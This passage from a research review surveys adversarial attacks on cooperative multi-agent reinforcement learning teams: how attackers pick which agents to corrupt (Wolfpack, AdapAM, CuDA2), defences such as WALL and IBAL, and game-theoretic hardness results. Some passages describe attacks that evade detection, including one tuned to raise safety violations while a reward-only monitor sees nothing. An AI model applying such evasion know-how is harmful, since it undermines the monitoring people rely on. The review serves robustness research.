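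Celli and Gatti found a similar pattern in random games with several moves. For three-player games with about 2,000 possible endings, the worst-case ratio between the payoff of a team that can exchange messages and that of a team with only shared randomness is above 45, but the average they measured was below 2. The loss increased as they hid more of the game from the players.

All of these figures come from abstract games, and none measures an attack on a learning system. The random games may also understate the loss for attacks that need several attackers at once, because almost every combination of choices in a table of random payoffs earns the team something. An attack that fails unless every member takes part is closer to the road game, where 24 of the 27 combinations earn nothing.

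## Which agents do attacks hit, and when, in larger simulated teams?

Attackers of a large team cannot calculate the best plan exactly, since ten victims with ten states each already have 10¹⁰ joint states. They must also choose which few of the many agents to attack, a choice that barely arises with two or three victims. Researchers have trained neural networks to make this choice in simulated battles, taxi fleets and flocks. Some attacks corrupt the same agents throughout, while others switch targets during the game.

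### Choosing a group in advance

In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) study an attacker that takes over k of a team's N agents before an episode begins and controls them until it ends. The attacker's only budget is k, and every agent counts equally toward it. One planner picks the group using records of the team's normal runs and the agents' starting states. It then trains a harmful policy, which each corrupted agent follows on its own. A corrupted agent sees its own state and the "mean field" (the distribution of states and actions across the whole team), but no other agent's individual state. The rest of the team keeps its usual policy.

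With 64 agents and k = 8, there are 4.4 billion possible groups. Training a harmful policy for one group takes about 1.4 hours, so trying them all would take some 700,000 years on one machine.

Li and his co-authors prove that choosing the most damaging group of agents to corrupt is NP-hard. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks the k sets from an overlapping collection that together contain the most elements. Each set becomes an agent, and each element becomes one unit of team reward. Corrupting an agent destroys every unit in its set, but a unit shared by several corrupted agents is lost only once. The team keeps the units that are not covered, so the most damaging group of k agents corresponds to the best choice of k sets. The corrupted agents in this construction have nothing to learn, so choosing the group is hard even when the harmful policy is obvious.

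For example, suppose the attacker can corrupt two of three agents. Agent A can disable sensors 1, 2, 3 and 4, agent B can disable 1, 2 and 5, and agent C can disable 3, 4 and 6. A does the most damage alone, but adding B or C disables only one more sensor, for a total of five. B and C together disable all six.

A greedy attacker, which always adds the agent that does the most extra damage, starts with A and ends with five. In coverage problems, its damage is always at least 63% of the maximum. That guarantee depends on overlap between agents, which makes an agent add less damage the later it is corrupted. But two agents can also back each other up, so that corrupting both does a lot of damage even though corrupting either one alone does little. A greedy attacker may then never find the pair, because it picks agents one at a time.

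### Predicting the damage

The attacker would like to compare groups without training a harmful policy for each. Li and colleagues do this with two neural networks, trained on 100 recorded runs of the unattacked team. One estimates Q, the reward that can be expected to follow each action in normal play. The other estimates what an agent's value would be under attack. At every step it deducts

(ε + ξ + εξ) · ‖Q‖

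from the agent's reward. Here ε is the attacker's degree of control over this agent, from 0 for none to 1 for full control, and ξ is the average of ε over the whole team. If the attacker has full control of every agent it corrupts, ξ is just the corrupted share of the team. ‖Q‖ measures the overall size of the agent's action values. The three terms stand for the agent's own harmful actions, those of its teammates, and the combination of both.

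The deduction comes from a standard result in optimisation, the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, which gives the worst effect of any change up to a certain size without a search. The paper concludes that the group predicted to be best is also the best in reality. This conclusion is too strong, for two reasons.

The formula allows for changes that no attacker could make. Suppose an agent always takes an action worth 10, and its only alternative is worth 4. An attacker that controls 10% of the agent's choices can reduce its expected reward by at most 0.6. With the norm used in the tests, the agent's own term alone deducts 0.1 × (10 + 4) = 1.4. If both actions were worth 100 more, the real loss would still be 0.6, but the deduction would be 21.4. Agents that earn a lot therefore look vulnerable whether or not a bad action would greatly reduce their reward.

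The formula also can't account for overlap, such as A and B disabling some of the same sensors, because it includes only the number of corrupt teammates and not their identities. Taken as written, it gives each agent a fixed score, the discounted sum of its ‖Q‖ over a normal run. Adding an agent to a group of a given size then lowers the team's predicted value by (1 + ξ) times that agent's score, whoever else is in the group. The best group is therefore the k agents with the highest scores, which reduces an NP-hard problem to sorting a list.

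When Li and his co-authors trained the harmful policies and ran the attacks, the predictions still correlated strongly with the actual results (0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a taxi fleet). A constant overestimate affects neither the correlation nor the choice between groups, so the overestimates may do little harm.

### Greedy and learned selection

Both of the paper's selection methods pick agents one at a time and measure success by the fall in the team's average predicted value. The greedy method picks the agent that gives the largest immediate fall, which takes less than a second of computing in the battle game. The learned method uses reinforcement learning, so it can pick an agent that becomes useful only after later picks.

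The tests covered three simulations:

- Battle, in which an army of 64 or 144 agents fights another army on a grid
- Taxi, in which 50 or 100 taxis serve a map of 100 zones
- Vicsek, a flock of 100 or 400 agents that steer to match their neighbours' direction

The attacker fully controlled between 4% and 72% of the agents. In 17 of the 18 tasks, one of the two methods did more damage than all five alternatives, which included choosing agents at random and choosing those with the most neighbours in view. The exception was a fleet of 100 taxis with 16 corrupted. In the larger battle with 18 corrupted agents, the army scored 731 when the attacker chose them at random, 650 under the best alternative, and 505 under learned selection.

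These scores don't show what share of the team's reward the attacks destroyed, because the comparison includes no scores without an attack. The taxi results are also odd, since the reported score rises as more taxis are corrupted, from 34 with 4 randomly chosen taxis out of 50 to 617 with 36. Comparing methods within a task is safer than comparing results across tasks.

Learned selection beat greedy selection in 10 of the 18 tasks. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 18 tosses about 41% of the time. The result was clearer in a further set of tests, where the attacker corrupted half of the agents, mostly with only partial control over each, and learned selection won in 13 of 14 settings. With 72 of 144 soldiers corrupted and 30% control over each, the army scored 40 under greedy selection, −77 when the attacker picked the best-connected soldiers,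 and −152 under learned selection.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to corrupted agents reinforcing one another, which matters more when there are many of them. That is plausible in the game itself, but the formula can't explain the advantage, because greedy selection would already be optimal if the formula held exactly. The training procedure uses a numerical search rather than the formula to estimate the effect of changed actions, and its networks make errors, so either could have produced the difference.

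One of the alternatives tried to learn which agents to attack and the harmful policy together, and it did worse in almost every task. It could have chosen any group the other methods chose, but it received feedback only after it had picked a whole group and trained the policy. The single jammer that lost to a team of separately learning jammers had a similar problem.

### Which agents are vulnerable?

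In Battle, the agents with the highest predicted vulnerability stood on the side facing the enemy. The best-connected soldiers tend to be in the middle of the crowd, away from the fighting, which may be why the number of neighbours was a poor guide there. In Taxi, the agents with the highest predicted vulnerability were near the centre of the map, where most ride requests come from. These positions partly reflect the formula, which gives higher scores to agents with high rewards. But the groups chosen using it did more damage, so agents with high rewards were probably good targets in these games.

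The paper also maps how one corrupted agent affects its teammates, and reports that in Battle it mainly harms agents in the same row. But the calculation includes only the share of the team that is corrupted, not the corrupted agent's position, so the map can't show which teammates that agent affects.

An attacker that doesn't know the rewards must choose its targets another way. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of all the others. To attack only m agents, the attacker chooses the m whose observations the network predicts best. The idea is that these agents hold the information on which most of the team agrees, so deceiving them should cause the most confusion. This method can select different agents than one based on rewards, because a lone soldier on the front line may be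 worth a lot to the team but see things that nobody else sees.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) attack teams of 3 to 10 units in the video game *StarCraft II*. When an enemy threatens one unit, its teammates may heal it or move to shield it. The Wolfpack attack exploits this by hitting one unit and then the teammates that would help it.

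The attack overrides units' actions directly. For one step, it forces a randomly chosen unit to take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team. For the next three steps, it does the same to m of that unit's teammates. To choose them, it calculates how much the initial attack lowers the team's estimated value and how one round of training would adjust the other units' action values to make up for the loss. It targets the m units whose preferences would shift most, because they are likely to help the team recover.

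The combined damage from these attacks is not just the sum of their separate effects. Hitting a helper may achieve little while no unit needs help, but a lot just after an attack on the unit it would protect. In such cases, the final bracket in the formula for two victims is negative, which favours spreading the attack over both. Unlike in that formula, the attacks here come one after the other.

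A planner decides when to begin a four-step attack. Using a neural network that predicts how the battle would continue, it estimates how much value the team would lose during the attack if it started now or at any of the next 19 steps. If all 20 starting times look equally good, the planner attacks now with a probability of 5%. If attacking now would reduce the team's value by one unit more than attacking at any other time, the probability rises to about 28%.

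The planner's rule doesn't depend on how much time or how many attacks remain. So unlike an optimal attacker with an all-time budget, the planner doesn't become less selective as the battle nears its end, and it can finish with attacks unused.

### Was the comparison fair?

Lee and his co-authors compared Wolfpack with attackers that hit one unit at a time. Across six maps, a team with no special defence won 98.7% of its battles when nobody attacked it, 69.6% against the one-unit attackers, and 39.4% against Wolfpack.

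The budget in this comparison is the number of attacked steps. According to an appendix, it was the same for every attack on a given map, although the paper's tables give conflicting values of four and eight steps for the two smallest maps. The number of units hit differed between attacks. In four steps, a one-unit attacker changes at most 4 actions, while Wolfpack can change 1 + 3m. The table gives this number for each map, along with the team's win rates.

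| Team | Follow-up units (m) | Actions Wolfpack can change in four steps | Win rate against one-unit attackers | Win rate against Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 1 | 4 | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3 stalkers | 1 | 4 | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 2 | 7 | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8 marines | 3 | 10 | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 9 units of three types | 4 | 13 | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| 10 units of three types | 4 | 13 | 70.6% | 10.4% |

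On the four maps where Wolfpack could hit more units than the one-unit attackers, it lowered the win rate by an average of 40 percentage points more than they did. On the two maps where both could hit the same number, the average difference was 12 points, and Wolfpack did much better against the marines but worse against the stalkers. Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on teams trained with two other algorithms, and Wolfpack did more damage to these teams on both of the equal maps, by 3 to 34 points. A good part of the overall difference therefore probably comes from hitting more units rather than from choosing them well.

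The paper's ablations, which replaced one part of the attack at a time, give better evidence on the choice of targets and times. The researchers ran them on the maps with 8 marines and with 10 mixed units because the differences between methods were largest there. Picking both the follow-up units and the times at random, while keeping the number of units the same, did less damage than the full attack. So did picking only the times at random, or picking the nearest teammates instead of the predicted helpers. Starting with the unit whose loss would hurt most, instead of a random one, made the attack slightly stronger on the 10-unit map. Targets and times therefore both matter when the number of hits is equal, at least on these two maps.

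### One target, several targets or all of them

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, limit their attack, AdapAM, to one agent per step, but the target can change at every step. The attacker uses a learned rule to choose an agent and a harmful action for it based on the state of the game. It then tries to induce that action by showing the agent a false observation. Since the attacker cannot see inside the victims' networks, it trains imitations of them and uses these to work out the false observations.

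Attacking one agent at a time keeps the learning problem small. On the largest map, 27 marines fight 30 enemies, and each marine has 36 possible actions. An attacker that chooses one marine and one action for it has 972 options, whereas choosing an action for every marine would give it about 10⁴².

The budget is the share of steps attacked, which was 100% in the main tests. AdapAM cut the win rate of a team of 8 marines from 100% to zero. A method that sent false observations to the same marine throughout cut it to 32%, and one that took direct control of a fixed marine cut it to 25%. On all eight tasks, being able to switch targets did more damage than complete control of one agent. The best target seems to change during a game, as it does on the ring, where fooling the agent at place 2 does the most damage in the last step.

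An attack that added random noise to every agent's observations did more damage than AdapAM in the two largest teams. Against the 27 marines, for example, it cut the win rate from 94% to 23%, compared with 28% for AdapAM. Each agent matters less in a large team, so attacking one of them does less damage. In the other six tasks, AdapAM did at least about as well as the noise, because random noise is a poor way to attack every agent. An attacker that can reach every agent can still choose to deceive only one, so its best attack is never weaker than the best attack on a single agent.

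Attackers may have reasons other than a budget to leave most agents alone. The tests by Chen and co-authors also included a method for detecting abnormal actions.

The detector's score, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, was 0.91 for the noise attack on the 27 marines but only 0.36 for AdapAM. The gap was smaller for the 8 marines, at 0.86 for the noise attack and 0.59 for AdapAM. If detection ends an attack, each extra target puts the attack at greater risk, even when the attacker can reach that target without extra effort.

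Zhu and colleagues provide a cleaner test of how much the number of victims matters, because they choose the corrupted agents at random. They also measure harm differently, by counting safety violations. The attack aims to increase these while leaving the team's reward intact, so a monitor that tracks only the reward would not detect it. In a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, corrupting three agents caused between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many extra violations as corrupting one, depending on how the team had been trained. Their upper bound for a single step grows with the square of the number of corrupted agents, so it would have allowed nine times as many.

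Larger perturbations helped less reliably. With two or three corrupted agents, the attack was strongest at a perturbation size of about 0.06, with no further gain beyond that. This fits the exact models, in which extra effort on a victim that is already certain to be fooled is wasted. But a false observation can also fail for other reasons, such as pushing the victim towards a harmless action.

Like Wolfpack, this attack accounts for teammates that try to limit the harm, but it doesn't attack them. It picks the actions for the corrupted agents that would do the most harm if the others responded as well as they could within a certain range. In a driving test with one corrupted agent, the attack worked best when it allowed for a moderate response. Zhu and co-authors also define a measure of how far the harm from corrupting several agents together differs from the sum of the harms from corrupting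 each alone. For two agents, this measure corresponds to the final bracket in the two-victim formula, with the sign reversed.

### What counts as a single attacker?

The phrase "single attacker" has two meanings in this literature. In the theory of optimal attacks, it usually means one decision-maker that can reach every victim, which is the strongest possible attacker. In comparisons such as the Wolfpack one, a "single-agent" attack targets one victim at a time and is quite weak.

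Wolfpack's success doesn't show that several attackers are stronger than one, because a single planner with access to every unit's action values runs the whole attack. An omniscient attacker could copy it. The one-unit attackers come from an evolving population, but each test uses only one of them.

*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a real group of attackers by adding traitors to a team of six or eight marines. A traitor cannot attack its teammates directly, but it can block and bump into them, which changes what they observe. The traitors' reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. It is hard to learn from this reward alone which movements did the harm, so the traitors also get a bonus for moving the game into states unfamiliar to a separate network. The bonus depends on the change in unfamiliarity from one step to the next, so that it speeds up learning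 without altering which policy is best.

The table compares how the five attacks divide the work.

| Attack | Who chooses the targets | What the budget limits | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable Agent Identification (Li and colleagues) | One planner, before the start | Number of corrupted agents | Each corrupted agent, from its own state and the mean field |
| Wolfpack (Lee and colleagues) | One planner, during the game | Number of attacked steps | The planner |
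| AdapAM (Chen and colleagues) | One planner, at every step | Share of steps attacked, with one agent per step | The planner |
| MinMax (Zhu and colleagues) | Random choice | Number of corrupted agents and size of each perturbation | The planner |
| CuDA2 (Chen and colleagues) | No explicit choice | Number of traitors | The traitors |

None of these attacks combines separate budgets with pair costs. A traitor has to get close to a marine to block it, so distance matters, but getting there takes time rather than using up a limited budget. In the other four attacks, every agent is equally easy to reach.

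In the model of Li and his co-authors, each corrupted agent has something like a separate budget. Its degree of control ε, which can differ between corrupted agents, limits how often it may act harmfully at any step. An agent cannot save its share for later or pass it to another, as with the per-step budgets of Lu and colleagues. However, every corrupted agent in the tests had the same ε, so the tests do not show whether an uneven division would have changed which agents were worth corrupting.

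## Does a defence trained against one attacker hold against several?

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a team learns while an attacker interferes with it. The team treats a fixed attacker as part of the environment, just as an attacker usually treats a fixed team, and learns the policy that earns the most reward despite the interference. The result depends on the attacker chosen for training. If every attack in training hits one agent at a time, the team can learn to rely on help from the agents that aren't under attack.

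Lee and colleagues tested this in *StarCraft II*. They took teams trained without attackers and trained them further with several defences. ROMANCE, an older method, trains teams against a varied and evolving population of attackers that each target one unit at a time. Lee and colleagues' own method, WALL, trains teams against Wolfpack, which targets one unit and then the teammates most likely to help it. The table gives average win rates over six maps, with five training runs for each.

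| Attacks during training | No attack | One-unit attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One-unit attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE works well against the kind of attack it trains for, but against Wolfpack it is no better than training with random interference. WALL remains effective against both attacks and does not reduce the team's performance when nobody attacks.

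Wolfpack hits more units than the one-unit attackers on four of the six maps, and on those maps ROMANCE's win rate fell from 87% against the one-unit attackers to 55% against Wolfpack. On the other two maps, where both hit the same number of units, it fell from 88% to 67%. That smaller fall came entirely from the map with three marines, where the win rate dropped from 86% to 35%. On the map with three stalkers, ROMANCE did slightly better against Wolfpack. So the choice and order of targets can probably defeat a defence even without extra hits, but one map is weak evidence.

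WALL's own results also call for some caution. The test attackers came from different training runs than the attackers WALL was trained against, but they used the same method, so WALL was tested on the kind of attack it was trained to resist. Its inventors ran all the tests, using only one game. Because Wolfpack has a single planner, the results don't cover attackers who act separately.

### WALL against an unfamiliar attack

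*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats WALL, and three of WALL's four authors later helped to develop it. The attack divides the team at random into two groups and is designed to stop each group from responding to the other. It blanks out the parts of an agent's observations that reveal most about what the other group is doing. It also sometimes forces the agents in the smaller group to take the actions least connected with the other group's. In a battle between marines, for instance, these agents retreat instead of advancing with the rest.

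Their defence, IBAL, trains a team under this attack. The paper gives results map by map, and averaging them over the same six maps produces this table:

| Training | No attack | One-unit attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 97% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 89% | 64% | 14% |
| WALL | 98% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
| IBAL | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

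Against the new attack, WALL does no better than ROMANCE. Learning to cope with attacks on several units evidently didn't teach the team's members to fight without seeing one another. The comparison is weaker evidence of which attack is stronger, because the new one can interfere at every step of a battle and Wolfpack at only a few. IBAL's 86% shows that a team can learn to withstand the new attack, although WALL remains better than IBAL against Wolfpack.

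A further test disabled one random unit, which none of the defences had trained for. Teams trained with IBAL won 80% of these battles on average, compared with 40% for ROMANCE, 38% for WALL and 25% for teams without adversarial training. This is better evidence that IBAL's protection is broad, but the test is not quite fair, because some of IBAL's settings were chosen by testing them in battles with a disabled unit, on at least two of the maps.

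There seems to be no independent test of WALL. The closest evidence from another group is a much broader study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). They ran more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances affected every agent slightly, and others affected one agent more strongly.

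A defence against one kind of attack often failed against another. A team that coped with altered actions across all its agents could fail when a single agent received false observations, so preparing for attacks on many agents doesn't necessarily protect against a severe attack on one.

Li and colleagues also found that better choices of ordinary training settings, such as learning rates, raised robustness by about 35% on average for standard learning methods and by about 66% for methods designed to be robust. Some of the differences between published defences may therefore come from their settings rather than from the attacks they train against.

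### How strong should the training attack be?

Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that training against the strongest attack available does not produce the best defence. They varied the number of teammates that Wolfpack attacks after its first target, and the team of eight marines learned the best defence when that number was three. With fewer, the team had too little practice at losing its helpers, and with four, learning deteriorated.

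IBAL shows the same pattern. Its attack hides some of what agents see of the other group, and hiding an intermediate amount worked best on both maps tested. If the attack hides too little, agents can go on cooperating as before and learn nothing new, and if it hides too much, they lose information they need to fight at all. Forcing actions too rarely or too often also made the defence worse.

The likely reason is that a team learns by comparing the results of different actions, and it can't learn from the comparison if it loses whatever it does. Varied attacks during training also help. Teams were less robust when Wolfpack always began with the unit whose loss would hurt most, instead of a random one. Concentrating the attacks on only the most critical moments also weakened the defence, presumably because the team saw too few other situations.

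An omniscient attacker with no budget limit is therefore a poor choice for the start of training. IBAL instead strengthens the attack gradually, raising the maximum probability of forced actions by a tenth whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles. A version that kept the probability fixed produced a weaker defence. The strongest attack is still useful for testing the finished policy.

Preparing for an omniscient attacker has another drawback, even if the team can compute its best policy exactly. Suppose that attackers on the ring can change a victim's "stay" at place 2 into "go left", but cannot change its other actions. In the last step, staying earns 9.38 if the attack fails and 0.2 if it succeeds, while going right earns 0.8 either way. A victim facing an attacker who always succeeds should go right. But if the real attackers' budgets let them succeed only half the time, staying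 earns 4.79 on average. Staying is better unless they succeed more than about 93% of the time.

Going right does at least guarantee the 0.8. A policy that guarantees some reward against an omniscient attacker guarantees the same reward against every group whose attacks that attacker could copy. A defender who wants such a guarantee without giving up so much could plan against a single attacker with the group's pooled budget and its real pair costs. This attacker can still copy anything the group can do with separate budgets, but it can't attack everyone at once for free.

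### Computing the best defence

Finding even a nearly optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard because the victim has to plan under partial observation, as McMahan and colleagues show. It has to work out its true state from everything it has observed so far, some of which may be false. This is hard even if the victim knows exactly which attack it faces.

If the victim always sees the true state, and the attackers can change only its actions, the defender can use backward calculation too:

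Vₜ(s) = max over a of min over a′ in B(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a′) · [R(s, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here a is the action the victim chooses, and B(s, a) is the set of actions the attacker can put in its place, including a itself. For each action, the victim assumes the worst replacement, then picks the action whose worst case is best. In the ring example, this rule makes the victim go right. McMahan and colleagues extend the method to attacks on the true state and to attacks on rewards that take finitely many values.

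The method also covers several attackers who share their information and follow one plan. It covers several victims too, although they may have to coordinate their choices. But the exact attacks of Lu and colleagues use false observations, so they are among the hard cases.

### Teams against teams

So far the attackers have acted as a single player. If neither the attackers nor the victims can coordinate their random choices, a natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. How hard it is to compute one depends on how many players each side has.

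Linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time when each side has one player. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is CLS-complete for a team against one opponent, even when the team has only two players. One can solve problems in CLS by moving downhill on a smooth surface until no small step leads lower, but this may take an enormous number of steps.

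Finding an equilibrium between two teams with exactly opposite goals is PPAD-complete when each team has two players, according to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026). Problems in PPAD always have a solution, because a path through a huge network has to end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. Finding an equilibrium among players with arbitrary interests is also PPAD-complete, so the team game is no easier in the worst case, despite having much more structure.

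CLS is part of PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the complete problems of either class. In practice, a team against one opponent differs from two against two when an approximate equilibrium is good enough. For a team against one opponent, known methods find one in time that grows polynomially with the required precision. For two against two, no such method exists unless P = PPAD, though a fast method could still exist for a fixed, rough precision.

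Lack of coordination causes this difficulty. If both sides had shared randomness, the game would again be a small linear programme, since ten actions per player give only 100 pairs per side. Attackers without shared randomness may do less damage (the price of uncorrelation), but they can also make the equilibrium harder for the defenders to compute.

The result is relevant to adversarial training because a team that trains against several attackers who are also learning is playing a game of this kind. Earlier research had found that some natural learning methods fail to converge even with two players on each side. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that the hardness of the problem explains this failure.

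Even if training reaches an equilibrium, the defence may be unsafe. In the convoy game, one equilibrium has both attackers waiting on road 1 while the convoy always takes road 2. If both attackers move to road 2, they stop it every time. An equilibrium protects the defender against changes by one attacker at a time, which isn't enough if the attackers can talk to each other.

### Several independent attackers

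The problem is easier when each attacker does its damage separately. Maddila and colleagues study a team that faces several adversaries. Each adversary's payoff depends only on its own action and the team's actions, and the team's loss is the sum of these payoffs. Their method finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and the required precision, even with many adversaries.

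The method repeats a cycle in which each adversary picks its best response to the team's current strategy, and then each team member shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the total loss. It then solves a linear programme to find adversary strategies that complete the equilibrium. The proof treats the adversaries as if a single adversary controlled them all. That adversary would have exponentially many joint actions, but because the losses add up, the method can treat each real adversary separately without listing the joint actions.

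In the paper's example, two team members guard two places against two adversaries. Each member goes to the first place with probability 0.8, and the team's expected loss is 0.64. A short calculation shows that the team can't do better, even with shared randomness. One guard cuts an adversary's payoff exactly half as much as two do, so only the average number of guards at each place matters.

Attackers who combine their efforts don't generally fit this framework. The earlier pair who could do damage of 10 only by striking together violates its main assumption, because each one's payoff depends on whether the other takes part. Attackers under the proportional effort rule fit it in the last step only if their combined effort on a victim never exceeds what it takes to fool it for certain, since beyond that point one attacker's effort makes another's worthless. The framework also covers only games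 with a single move, so it can't represent budgets that attackers save for later.

Having more adversaries can make defence easier. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trains a team of six to cooperate even though some members may take more than their share. The defence was trained with up to four of these free-riders and did worst in testing against just one. When there were two or more, less cooperative surplus was left to take, and they gained almost nothing on the paper's measure of free-riding. Training against one adapting free-rider also worked about as well as training against a population of four. However, these free-riders want a larger share for themselves, whereas attackers who only want to lower the team's total reward have no such reason to interfere with each other.

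A particular system may still have a good defence despite the hardness results, which show only that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can handle every case. Small cases such as the ring may be easy to solve by brute force. Some defences also avoid the difficult calculation by keeping the victim away from the attacker. In the 10×10 grid of McMahan and colleagues, the best defence was a path that ran between the two corners where attacks were possible. It was as short as the original path, so the victim still scored 3 whatever the attacker did.
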